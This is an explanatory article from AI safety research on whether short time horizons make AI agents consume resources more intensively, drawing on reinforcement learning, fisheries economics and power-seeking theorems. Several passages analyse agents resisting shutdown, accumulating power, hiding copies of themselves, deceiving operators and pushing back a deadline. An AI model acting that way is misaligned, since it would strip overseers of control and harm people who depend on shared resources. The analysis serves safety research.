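# Whether short-horizon AI agents use resources more intensively

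## Horizons, discounting and two ways to measure consumption

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its time horizon is how far into the future outcomes still affect those choices. A trading program has a short horizon if it counts only today's profit and a long one if it counts profit over the next decade. AI safety researchers study horizons because of what a capable agent might do if its goal leaves out something its designers wanted. Money, energy, computing power and access to machines help with almost any goal, so an agent with a long horizon has reason to gather a lot of them. Shortening the horizon seems to weaken that reason.

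A short horizon also weakens a reason for restraint. Suppose a farm gives control of its groundwater pumps to an agent that aims for the largest possible harvest and gives no weight to anything after this season. The agent has little reason to drill wells that will benefit harvests in ten years, but it also has no reason to leave water in the ground. Whether it would use fewer resources than a patient agent, or the same resources faster, depends partly on the resource and partly on what one measures.

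### Discount factors, discount rates and horizons

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. At each time step the agent acts and receives a reward, and it tries to maximize the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. The discount compounds, so a reward *k* steps away counts γ^*k* times as much as an immediate one.

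Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the effect with a fork in a path. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10, and the right branch gives a delayed reward of 200. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.4, the delayed reward is worth 5.12 to the agent at the fork, so it goes left. At γ = 0.5 the delayed reward is worth 12.5, so the agent goes right. In another fork, the left branch again gives 10, but the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. Only agents with middling discount factors go right. A very impatient agent discounts the 50 too heavily to choose it, while a very patient one gives nearly full weight to the loss that follows. Lengthening an agent's horizon therefore need not shift its behavior steadily in one direction.

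The usual measure of the horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ) (*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning). The agent's whole future therefore carries as much weight as 1/(1−γ) undiscounted steps. A γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, 0.9 gives about 10 and 0.5 gives 2.

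A horizon's length in real time depends on the length of each step. The OpenAI Dota team (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a team video game in steps of 0.133 seconds. Even with a discount factor of 0.9993, its horizon was only about three minutes. When the team resumed training with longer horizons, up to 6–12 minutes, the agent won more often. The team also noticed that its agent used consumable items and slow-recharging abilities more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. The team did not test whether the three-minute horizon caused this, and it suspected that hand-designed parts of the reward had shaped the agent's style of play.

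A discounting agent gives rewards gradually less weight the further away they are, with no sharp cutoff. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its immediate value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, defines the horizon more flexibly as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. For γ = 0.99, half of the weight falls within the first 69 steps and all but 1% within the first 459.

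Discounting can reflect a risk of termination instead of impatience. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that it can model a process with a 1−γ chance of ending at any step, such as a robot that may break down. An agent that values every step equally but faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each one has the same objective as an agent with γ = 0.99 and no risk of shutdown.

Economists usually express impatience as a discount rate, δ, which is related to the discount factor γ by γ = 1/(1+δ). A more impatient agent has a higher discount rate. Discount factors of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5 correspond to rates of about 1%, 11% and 100% per step.

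The two terms are easy to confuse because some writers on AI call the discount factor the "discount rate". *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes agents with "a time discount rate of zero", meaning agents that count only the present. To an economist, an agent with a discount rate of zero gives the distant future as much weight as today. The forum usage follows *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which also calls γ the discount rate. Symbols vary too. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Internal Conflict & Hyperbolic Discounting* use δ for the factor and *r* for the rate. Below, γ is always the factor and δ is always the rate.

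### Fixed windows and fully myopic agents

An agent can also have a short horizon without discounting. It may instead have a fixed window, a period within which all outcomes count equally and after which none count. For example, an agent tasked with making as much money as possible by midnight values a dollar equally at noon and at 11:59 p.m., but places no value on a dollar at 12:01 a.m. In reinforcement learning, this corresponds to an undiscounted episode with a set final step. Leike's thesis covers both discounting and fixed windows with a single definition, in which an agent may have a step after which it "does not care what happens".

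A discounting agent's horizon stays the same length over time. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps today and will be 100 steps next year. The agent with the midnight window has a horizon that shrinks as midnight approaches, from twelve hours at noon to one hour at 11 p.m.

A myopic agent has a very short horizon, and a fully myopic agent, with γ = 0, counts only the present step. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a simple test in which pressing a button earns the agent 1 point in the current round but loses it 10 points in the next. A fully myopic reward-maximizer presses the button every time, so from the second round on it has a net loss of 9 points per round. (The post also describes unusual forms of reasoning that could lead such an agent not to press it.) Myopia would not reduce the agent's total reward if actions had no later effects, but resource use almost always has them, because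 whatever the agent takes now is unavailable later.

### Extent, intensity and remaining stock

An oil field is a fixed stock, so each barrel taken leaves one fewer. A fish population is a regrowing stock, which replaces part of what people take as long as enough fish are left. Its maximum sustainable yield is the largest harvest per period that it can replace indefinitely. Either kind of stock may also require equipment before it yields anything. For example, an agent can't extract oil under deep water without a drilling platform. An agent's extraction capacity is the equipment, access or skill that limits how much it can take per step.

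"Using more resources" can then mean at least two things. Extent is the total amount an agent takes over all time, and how widely it reaches to get that amount. Intensity is the share of the available stock that it takes per unit of time. Fisheries scientists call intensity the exploitation rate, according to a glossary from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. An exploitation rate of 10% per year means that fishing removes a tenth of the available stock each year.

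An agent that drains one small well in an afternoon has a very high intensity and a tiny extent, while one that draws 1% a year from every aquifer on a continent has a low intensity and an enormous extent. Someone who worries about an AI system acquiring power will mostly care about extent, while someone who depends on the well will care about intensity. Anyone who arrives later will care about the remaining stock, which is the amount of the resource left when the agent stops or its window closes.

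### Dividing a fixed stock

The cake-eating problem, a standard exercise in economics, shows how these measures differ. *The Cake-Eating Problem* (Schmidheiny and Wälti, 2002) introduces it with a girl who must decide how much of a cake to eat each day. In the general version, an agent has a stock of size *W* and chooses how much to take at each step. Its reward is the logarithm of the amount it takes, so going from one unit to two is worth as much as going from ten to twenty. These diminishing returns are the agent's only reason to spread out its consumption, while discounting gives it a reason to consume sooner.

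The best plan balances the two. If the agent takes an amount *c* at some step, a little more at that step adds reward at the rate 1/*c*. Waiting one step multiplies the gain by γ. The agent cannot improve its plan by shifting a sliver of the stock from one step to the next only if

1/*c*(now) = γ / *c*(next), which means *c*(next) = γ × *c*(now).

So each slice is γ times the one before. Because the slices must add up to *W*, the first is (1−γ)*W*. The same calculation applies to whatever is left at each later step, so the agent always takes a share 1−γ of the remaining stock. After *t* steps, a fraction γ^*t* of *W* remains. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the same solution.

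The agent divides the stock across steps in proportion to its discount weights. With γ = 0.99 it takes 1% of what is left at each step, so half the stock is gone after about 69 steps, which also account for half of the agent's total weight on the future. With γ = 0.5, half the stock is gone after one step.

An agent with a window of *T* steps, an initial stock *W* and no discounting has no reason to favor any step over another, so it takes *W*/*T* at each step and leaves nothing. The amount it takes stays constant, but its intensity, the share of the remaining stock it takes, rises as the stock shrinks. With ten steps, it takes 10% of the stock at the first step, half of what is left at the ninth and all of it at the tenth.

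| Agent | Share of the stock taken at the first step | Steps until half is gone | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 1% | 69 | 90% | 37% |
| γ = 0.9 | 10% | 7 | 35% | 0.003% |
| γ = 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0.1% | practically nothing |
| Window of 100 steps | 1% | 50 | 90% | nothing |
| Window of 10 steps | 10% | 5 | nothing | nothing |

Every agent in the table uses up the whole stock, though some do so only in the limit of infinite time. The extent of their consumption is therefore equal, and under these assumptions a shorter horizon only increases its intensity, meaning how fast an agent uses a fixed stock. The amount left at a given time can still differ. If the operators switch the agent off after 100 steps, they recover more than a third of the stock from the agent with γ = 0.99 and nothing from the agent with a 100-step window, although both took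 1% in the first step.

An agent can have both a window and a discount factor. In the ten-day version that Schmidheiny and Wälti describe, the cake spoils after the last day and the girl also prefers to eat sooner. With γ = 0.9, she would eat about 15% of the cake on the first day and finish it on the last day by eating about 6%.

The shape of the discounting also affects how fast an agent consumes. MIT OpenCourseWare describes a decision maker with present bias, who applies an extra penalty to all rewards after the current step. If γ is 0.9 and the penalty halves the value of those rewards, this agent takes 18% of the remaining stock at each step instead of 10%. At every step it prefers to take only 10% from the next step on, but when the next step comes it takes 18% again.

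### What the example assumes

These results depend heavily on the logarithm. QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I* solves the problem for a wider family of rewards, with a parameter, here called σ (sigma), for how quickly returns diminish. The agent takes a share of 1 − γ^(1/σ) at each step, and the logarithm is the case σ = 1. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the share rises from 1% at σ = 1 to about 10% at σ = 0.1 and 63% at σ = 0.01. As σ approaches zero, reward becomes proportional to the amount taken, and an agent with any discount factor below 1 takes everything at the first step. This case matters for AI because a designer may well specify a goal as a plain count of something, such as one point per barrel. When waiting brings no benefit, only its extraction capacity slows that agent down, however patient it is.

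The example also has a single user. *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players* (Mitra and Sorger, 2014) models several users drawing on the same fixed stock, each choosing its best response to the others. The share they take together rises with their impatience and with their number. With σ = 0.5, a single user takes 2% of the stock per step if γ = 0.99 and 19% if γ = 0.9. Two users who both have γ = 0.99 take about 25% between them, according to the paper's equilibrium condition. In this case, adding one equally patient rival speeds up depletion more than cutting the lone user's horizon from 100 steps to 10. Each user knows that the other may take whatever it leaves behind. When several users draw on one stock and none can keep the others out, the situation is called open access.

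The resource in the example also doesn't regrow. When a stock can replace itself, patience can change the total harvest as well as its timing. In teaching notes on a fishery model, Murakami finds that a user whose discount rate exceeds the stock's growth rate depletes the stock completely.

Finally, the example assumes that extraction costs nothing and that there is nothing to invest in. If the stock lay behind an expensive drilling platform, an agent with a short enough horizon might never touch it. And if the agent could use part of what it takes to build tools for reaching other stocks, a patient agent might end up with far more than *W*. The example rules that out by giving every agent the same stock and no way to get another. It can show how a short horizon changes intensity, but the equal extents follow from the setup, and the main argument for short horizons as a safety measure is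 about extent.

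## The view that short horizons restrain resource use

Supporters of short horizons expect them to limit the total resources an agent takes. If an agent gives no weight to anything after tonight, many of the things that would make it powerful aren't worth acquiring.

### An agent with one day to make money

A contributor to an online AI safety forum proposed an agent that would maximize the expected amount of money in one bank account for one day, and then maximize the probability of shutting itself off. It would tell the time from a consensus of satellites or deep-space probes. The contributor accepted that the agent might do a lot of damage in pursuit of money, but expected the damage to be limited in reach and thought the agent probably wouldn't end the world.

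The reasoning concerns what AI safety researchers call convergent instrumental goals, intermediate aims such as becoming more capable or avoiding shutdown that help with many final goals. These two aims tend to take effort now and bring benefits later, so the contributor thought them much less likely to be useful over a single day. Other worrying behavior, such as hiding copies of itself on other machines or deceiving its operators about a trade, could still help the agent before the deadline. After the deadline, though, the copies would have no reason to pursue money, and the agent would have no clear reason to keep up the deception.

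A one-day limit also restricts what the agent can be used for. The contributor conceded that such an agent could not stop another group from building a dangerous AI, because that would require longer-lasting effects. The contributor proposed the limit as a routine precaution that many developers could adopt, not as a complete solution.

One reader objected that this agent only changes its objective at the deadline rather than having a limited horizon, and that ending the world would be a very reliable way to keep anyone from turning it back on. The contributor replied that the agent gets credit for shutting off, not for staying off, so it has no reason to care whether someone restarts it. Designers could also give it an off switch that almost always works, so that drastic measures would add very little. Raising the certainty of shutdown from 99.99% to 99.999% adds 0.009 percentage points.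 If the agent values shutdown at $1 million, that increase is worth $90 to it, and it would find most ways of making money more attractive.

The point about staying off is the stronger part of this reply, because the $90 comparison only works while the agent can still earn money. After the deadline, shutdown is its only objective, and even a tiny improvement is worth pursuing unless doing so has a downside. The contributor later suggested adding such a downside by making the shutdown reward shrink with delay, slowly at first and then quickly. An agent that spent a month making sure of its own shutdown would then lose much of the reward. A plain fixed window, like the midnight deadline described earlier, avoids the problem because it doesn't give the agent a second objective, but then nothing in the agent's goal makes it stop.

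The agent might also try to push the deadline back. The contributor imagined preventing this with a space probe, launched ten years in advance, that broadcasts the time with a cryptographic signature the agent cannot forge. An agent only slightly more capable than people would need a long time to become able to tamper with the probe, and its shutdown reward would shrink in the meantime. The scheme would not help if the agent could do great damage within hours, or if its operators started a new copy every day.

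### Acquiring resources as an investment

The argument for restraint applies to discounting agents as well as to agents with deadlines. Acquiring resources usually means spending something first, such as money on a machine or time on gaining access to one, and the benefits come later. An agent that gives little weight to later steps will often decide that the benefits don't justify the spending.

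Suppose an agent can pay 1 unit of reward now to get 0.05 units at every later step, forever. The first payment arrives one step from now and counts for 0.05γ, the next for 0.05γ², and so on. Their total value to the agent is

0.05 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.05γ/(1−γ).

The investment is worthwhile only if the payments are worth more than 1 unit, which requires γ above 1/1.05, or about 0.952. With γ = 0.9, they are worth 0.45 units and the agent doesn't invest. With γ = 0.99, they are worth 4.95 units and it does. Equivalently, the agent invests when the return of 5% per step is higher than its discount rate δ.

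Deadlines produce a similar threshold. An agent with a fixed window and no discounting recovers the unit it invests after 20 returns, so it invests only if more than 20 later steps remain. With a window of 100 steps, it expands for most of the window and stops when 20 later steps remain.

| Return per step on 1 unit | Discount factor above which the agent invests | Later steps that must remain in a fixed window |
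|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990 | more than 100 |
| 5% | 0.952 | more than 20 |
| 20% | 0.833 | more than 5 |
| 100% | 0.5 | more than 1 |

The difference in extent can be very large. If an agent reinvests everything it earns at 5% per step, its holdings grow about 130-fold in 100 steps, while those of an agent that declines the investment don't grow. This gap, which the cake-eating example ruled out, is the main reason to expect a short horizon to limit an agent's total consumption.

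But the faster an agent can turn resources into more resources, the shorter its horizon has to be to stop it from expanding. A one-day limit rules out building a power station, but it may not rule out renting more computing power at nine in the morning to run a trading strategy that earns back the rental cost by ten.

The same reasoning applies to avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step while it is on, and its operators plan to switch it off after the current step. The later steps are worth γ/(1−γ) units to it now, so that is the most it would give up now to prevent the shutdown. An agent with γ = 0.99 would give up at most 99 units, one with γ = 0.9 at most 9, and one with γ = 0.5 at most 1. A fully myopic agent would give up nothing. A lower γ therefore reduces how much an agent will give up to stay on, but an agent with γ = 0.9 will still resist shutdown if resisting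 means losing only one step's reward.

An agent with a constant discount factor has no reason to rewrite itself to be more patient, because a more patient version would give up rewards that the agent values more for rewards that it values less. The present-biased agent from the previous section would have a reason to make its future self more patient if it could alter its own goal, because it always prefers to consume more slowly from the next step on. Developers who rely on a short horizon therefore have to consider whether the discount factor is constant, as well as how steeply the agent discounts.

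### What the power-seeking theorems say about horizons

The investment example concerns one agent with one goal, but a series of mathematical results describes what agents would do across many possible goals. In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Markov decision processes, which model an environment as a set of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns a reward to each state. The researchers kept the environment fixed and asked which actions would be optimal for most reward functions.

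"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. The calculation starts with the discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect from that state, averaged over reward functions. It then subtracts the average reward for the state itself, which the agent can no longer influence, and multiplies by (1−γ)/γ to put the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

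One of their small examples shows how power depends on the horizon. The reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. From position A, the agent must pass through one particular state, and then it chooses among three final states and stays in its choice forever. From position B, it chooses between two final states right away. The best of three random rewards averages 3/4, the best of two averages 2/3 and a state the agent had no choice about averages 1/2. So

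power of A = (1−γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4, and power of B = 2/3.

A gives an agent more power than B only if γ is above 2/3. An agent with γ = 0.9 has a power of 0.725 at A, which is more than it would have at B, while an agent with γ = 0.5 has only 0.625 at A and would be better placed at B. The agent has to wait one step to use the extra option. The impatient agent still has an interest in power, since it is better off in the position that gives it more control soon. Turner (2022) similarly suggests, in the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that greedier agents might accumulate short-term power and farsighted ones long-term power.

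The 2019 results cover the two extremes of the discount factor, γ. As γ approaches 0, an optimal agent takes the best immediate reward, and no action is favored across goals. As γ approaches 1, optimal agents tend to steer toward parts of the environment from which they can reach more final states. In a grid world from a standard AI textbook, 10 of 11 reward functions lead a sufficiently patient agent to avoid one particular final state, which Turner and colleagues use to represent shutdown. They also proved that the discount factor affects an agent's best plan only in environments where it might have to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

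The blog post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* extends the argument to discount factors strictly between 0 and 1. It describes a traveler choosing which colored gem to visit first. The blue gem opens up every route that a red gem does, plus some others, so it is more likely to be the best choice for any discount factor in that range.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) presents the mature form of the theory, which bases the results on symmetries in the environment. Suppose that going right gives an agent a copy of every option it would have on the left, plus at least one more worth having. If the rewards of any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favor going right as favor going left, under some conditions on how the two branches connect. This holds for every discount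 factor from 0 to 1.

Even a very impatient agent would tend to prefer more options if it gave up nothing to get them. This is compatible with the view that short horizons restrain agents, because the investment argument applies only to resources that an agent must give something up to get. The copied options have to match step for step, so reaching them takes no longer on the right than on the left, and a little concern for the future is enough to make the extra options attractive. When extra options require a delay, as at position A, the agent also has to be patient enough.

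The results that most resemble the usual worries about AI hold only for very patient agents. Turner and colleagues prove that agents tend to avoid shutdown in a wide range of environments when γ = 1, where an agent cares only about its long-run average reward. They also show that power changes smoothly near that point, so an action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 also does so for discount factors close enough to 1. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorems support the view at the extremes, but they don't establish that an agent seeks steadily fewer resources as its horizon shortens.

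The theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally, which real agents rarely do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extend the analysis to other ways of making decisions, including ones learned from experience.

### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes what these theorems imply about real AI systems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The third claim is much stronger than the other two. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of punishment, because fairness and other people's welfare also matter. An agent's other values could restrain it in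 the same way.

Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues offer little argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. By their definition, an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which could include saving whales or benefiting humanity. An agent can keep its options open without taking anything from anyone.

Another part concerns how the theorems count options. Suppose the single shutdown state were replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of all the agent's other options, so by the theorems' logic most agents should tend to go there. If they do, designers have an easy way to keep agents out of trouble. But a sophisticated agent might stay away because it sees that Dreamland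 is hardly different from shutdown, in which case counting states is a poor guide to whether agents avoid shutdown.

Thorstad also argues that shuffling an agent's rewards reveals little about how the agent will behave. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would be a robber if the two values were swapped. But this person isn't just lucky not to be a robber, because upbringing and moral learning made one set of values much more likely than the other. Training could do the same for an AI system. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, which makes some shuffled versions more likely than others, but they think it may still be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

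If Thorstad is right, the theorems give less reason to fear patient agents and so to prefer impatient ones. The investment threshold is unaffected because it describes a single agent with a known goal and doesn't count possible goals. But it only shows when expansion is worthwhile for an agent whose goal rewards resources and includes nothing that weighs against taking them. A patient agent with other values might decline the same investment.

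### Patience and aggression in the Gathering game

In an early experiment, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) tested how the discount factor affects competition between learning agents. Two agents play Gathering, a simple video game in which they collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a set delay. An agent can also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits "tag" the rival, removing it from the game for a while. Tagging earns no points, and aiming takes time the agent could have spent collecting apples. The agent benefits only later, when it has the apples to itself.

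Each agent learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much discounted reward each action will lead to. The two agents learned independently, each treating the other as part of the environment. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired most often when apples were scarce or tagging removed a rival for a long time.

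The researchers then varied the agents' discount factors. Agents with higher discount factors, which discount the future less steeply, attacked more readily. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the delay between tagging a rival and benefiting from its absence, which is what the investment argument would predict. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents did not learn to attack, because apples grew back faster than a single agent could pick them and there was nothing to gain from removing the other agent.

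The agents were tiny by today's standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and their behavior depended on what they managed to learn as well as on what would have earned more reward. Larger networks also led to more attacks in Gathering, apparently because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, the paper's second game, two wolves hunt a prey animal and earn more reward if both are nearby when one catches it. Agents with higher discount factors cooperated less in this game too, and caught prey alone more often. The delay between tagging a rival and benefiting from it can't explain that result, so a higher discount factor may have affected the agents' learning in other ways.

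The main limitation for resource use is that the researchers measured how often agents used the beam while both were in the game, not how many apples they consumed. A steeper discount therefore reduced conflict, but it may not have reduced consumption. Conflict may even reduce consumption, since an agent can't pick apples while it is out of the game. To classify Gathering under different conditions, Leibo and colleagues paired agents that had learned peaceful behavior with each other, and paired aggressive agents with each other. One of their criteria for calling the game a social dilemma was that two peaceful agents earn more than two aggressive ones. Points came only from apples, so wherever the game met this criterion, the peaceful pairs collected more apples.

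The agents in Gathering also could not exhaust their resource. Each apple grew back after the same delay no matter how many others the agents had picked, so picking every apple did not reduce later harvests. The game could show whether impatient agents put less effort into removing competitors, but not whether they leave more of the resource behind.

### Selling what is already there

The investment argument has the same gap. Suppose the one-day agent's bank account belongs to a delivery company, and the agent can also buy and sell the company's vans. It won't buy a new van, because the van would take far longer than a day to pay for itself. But the vans the company already owns are worth nothing to the agent after the deadline, so it has a reason to sell them before then for whatever price it can get.

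The earlier calculation also applies to assets an agent already has. An asset that yields 0.05 units at every later step is worth 4.95 units to an agent with γ = 0.99 and 0.45 units to an agent with γ = 0.9. If it can be scrapped for 0.5 units, the patient agent keeps it and the impatient one scraps it. The impatient agent values the asset too little to give up 1 unit to acquire it, and for the same reason it is willing to destroy it for half a unit. Many natural resources, such as a breeding population of fish, are assets that yield something every year and that nobody had to build. An agent unwilling to invest in more of them may still be willing to use up all those within reach.

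## The view that short horizons speed up depletion

Whether an impatient owner keeps a breeding population or uses it up depends on how fast it grows. Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, made this argument in two 1973 articles. Clark showed that a company with the sole right to hunt a slow-breeding species could, in some circumstances, make the most money by hunting it to extinction. *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (Munro and Sumaila, 2015) calls Clark's effect on the field revolutionary. Clark's argument is the main reason to expect an agent with a short horizon to use resources more intensively.

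### Whales and money in the bank

Economists could already explain overfishing without impatience. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, attributed it to common property, or open access, which gives crews little reason to leave fish that their rivals could catch. This suggests that a single owner would conserve the stock. In a 1962 study of the Pacific halibut fishery, Crutchfield and Zellner concluded that a sole owner would never reduce a stock below the level that produces the maximum sustainable yield, however high the owner's discount rate.

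Clark disagreed. Suppose a company has sole rights to a whale population that grows by 5% a year, and it can earn 10% a year on its money. Then "money in the bank grows faster than whales in the sea", as Cherfas puts it, a writer who reported on the International Whaling Commission and learned the argument from Clark's papers. The company makes the most money by killing every whale it can profitably reach and investing the proceeds, perhaps in exploiting another resource. Competition can't be the cause of the depletion, because the company has no rivals.

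The discount rate in Clark's argument is the return on other investments, which differs from impatience. A company that cared only about its wealth in 50 years would also kill the whales, because $100 grows to about $11,700 in that time at 10% and to about $1,150 at 5%. The argument therefore doesn't show that only shortsighted owners destroy slow-growing stocks. An agent that can reinvest what it takes at 10% may behave like the whaling company however patient it is, while an agent that can't reinvest would need a short horizon to do so.

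### The rule for a single owner

How much an owner leaves follows from a simple comparison. Let *S* be the number of fish left after a harvest and *F*(*S*) the number that the population adds by the next year. Suppose that harvesting costs nothing, that every fish is worth 1 unit of reward, and that the owner can take as many as it likes at once. If it leaves one more fish, it gives up 1 unit now. Next year it can take that fish plus the extra growth the fish made possible, which is the slope *F*′(*S*), and still leave *S* fish behind. So an extra fish is worth leaving as long as

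γ × (1 + *F*′(*S*)) > 1.

Since γ = 1/(1+δ), the owner harvests until *F*′(*S*) = δ. This is the investment threshold from the previous section, applied to fish instead of machines. The owner keeps the fish that return more than the discount rate and harvests the rest.

Logistic growth is the standard simple model of a population with limited room:

*F*(*S*) = *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*).

Here *K* is the size the population reaches if nobody harvests it, and *r* is its growth rate when it is small and has plenty of room. Yearly growth is highest at half of *K*, where it equals *rK*/4, the maximum sustainable yield. The slope of the curve is *r*(1 − 2*S*/*K*), and setting it equal to δ gives the stock that the owner leaves:

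*S*\* = (*K*/2)(1 − δ/*r*).

An owner with a discount rate δ of zero keeps the population at half of *K* and takes the maximum sustainable yield every year. As δ rises, the owner keeps a smaller population, and once δ reaches *r*, the owner harvests all of it.

In a population with *K* = 100,000 and *r* = 0.5, an owner with δ = 0.1 takes 60,000 fish at once, leaving 40,000, and then takes 12,000 a year. An owner with δ = 0.3 takes 80,000 at once, leaving 20,000, and then takes 8,000 a year. If δ is 0.5 or more, the owner takes all the fish. The table also covers a slow-breeding population with *r* = 0.05.

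| Growth rate *r* | Discount rate δ | Horizon in years | Taken at once | Taken each later year | Total after 20 more years | Total after 100 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 60,000 | 12,000 | 300,000 | 1,260,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 80,000 | 8,000 | 240,000 | 880,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 101 | 60,000 | 1,200 | 84,000 | 180,000 |
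| 0.05 | 0.03 | 34 | 80,000 | 800 | 96,000 | 160,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 11 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

When the stock breeds fast, the owner with δ = 0.3 has a larger total catch than the owner with δ = 0.1 for the first five years. After that its total is smaller, and the gap grows by 4,000 fish a year. Its intensity is higher throughout, since it removes 80% of the stock in the first harvest and about 29% in each later one, compared with 60% and 23% for the more patient owner. Impatience therefore raises intensity, as it did in the cake-eating example, but it also reduces extent when the stock regrows, which it did not do in that example.

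The impatient owner's lower total catch leaves no extra fish for anyone else, because the fish the owner doesn't take never hatch. Someone who worries about how much an agent takes in total might otherwise count the lower catch in favor of short horizons.

Whether a horizon is short or long depends on the resource. An owner with δ = 0.1 keeps 40,000 of the fast breeders and none of the slow ones. An owner keeps slow breeders only if its discount rate is below 5%, which means a horizon of more than 21 years. Even among owners who keep some, patience takes a long time to bring benefits. The owner with δ = 0.01 needs 50 years to overtake the one with δ = 0.03.

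An owner that discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future can deplete a stock more than it intends. The planner in *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate* discounts this way, so it draws the stock down early and plans to let it recover later. Suppose the owner of the fast breeder has δ = 0.1 but also takes 10% off the value of everything after the current year, a mild version of the present bias described earlier. It leaves about 29,000 fish instead of 40,000, planning to take none next year and to keep the stock at 40,000 from then on. But next year the 10% reduction applies again, so it takes about 10,000 more fish. Unless the owner foresees this, it postpones the recovery every year.

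### What Clark assumed about blue whales

Clark's own example was the blue whale. Clark assumed that hunting costs rise as whales become scarce, but that even the last whale would sell for more than it cost to catch. With whales multiplying by at most 10% a year, extinction maximized profit at interest rates above 21%. An owner with no hunting costs would take every whale at rates above 10%, so rising costs gave the whales some protection even in Clark's calculation.

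Perrings and Kinzig (2018), in *Biological Conservation and Economic Theory*, point out another assumption, that whales would not become more valuable as they became rarer. They start from the economist Harold Hotelling's 1931 rule that the owner of a mineral deposit should leave it in the ground as long as its value there grows faster than money invested elsewhere. A living stock can gain value through a rising price or its own growth, so its owner should compare the sum of the two rates with the owner's discount rate.

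A rising price can give an owner a reason to preserve some of a slow-breeding population. With *r* = 0.05 and a constant price, an owner with a discount rate of 7% harvests the whole population. If the price rises by 3% a year, the population only has to return about 4% a year, and the owner keeps about a tenth of the original stock. This only works if the owner's reward rises with the price, so an AI agent that always earns one point per whale doesn't have this reason to hold back.

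### When the last fish cost the most

Most harvesting costs money, and it usually becomes more expensive as the stock shrinks. A fishing crew burns as much fuel in a day of searching when fish are scarce as when they are plentiful. Suppose a fish sells for 1 unit and costs 15,000/*S* to catch, where *S* is the number of fish in the water. With 100,000 fish, each one costs 0.15 units to catch. With 30,000 it costs 0.5, and with 15,000 it costs 1. Below 15,000 the owner loses money on every fish, so even a fully myopic owner stops there.

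In Gordon's theory, competing crews fish a stock down to this floor. The economist Anthony Scott argued in 1955 that a sole owner who cared only about the current season would also reduce the stock toward it. So under these assumptions, extreme impatience and open access do the same damage.

A patient owner stops well above the floor, because leaving more fish also makes future fish cheaper to catch. The rule for how many to leave gains a second term:

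*F*′(*S*) + (yearly cost saving from one more fish) / (profit on one fish) = δ.

The next table applies this to the fast breeder, treating fishing and growth as continuous.

| Discount rate δ | Left if harvesting is free | Left if costs rise | Yearly harvest if costs rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40,000 | 50,500 | 12,500 |
| 0.3 | 20,000 | 39,000 | 11,900 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 31,400 | 10,800 |
| 1 | 0 | 22,900 | 8,800 |
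| Fully myopic | 0 | 15,000 | 6,400 |

Impatient owners still keep fewer fish, but costs make the difference much smaller. An owner with δ = 0.5 now takes 10,800 fish a year indefinitely instead of exhausting the stock. At δ = 0.1, the owner keeps slightly more than the 50,000 fish that give the maximum sustainable yield.

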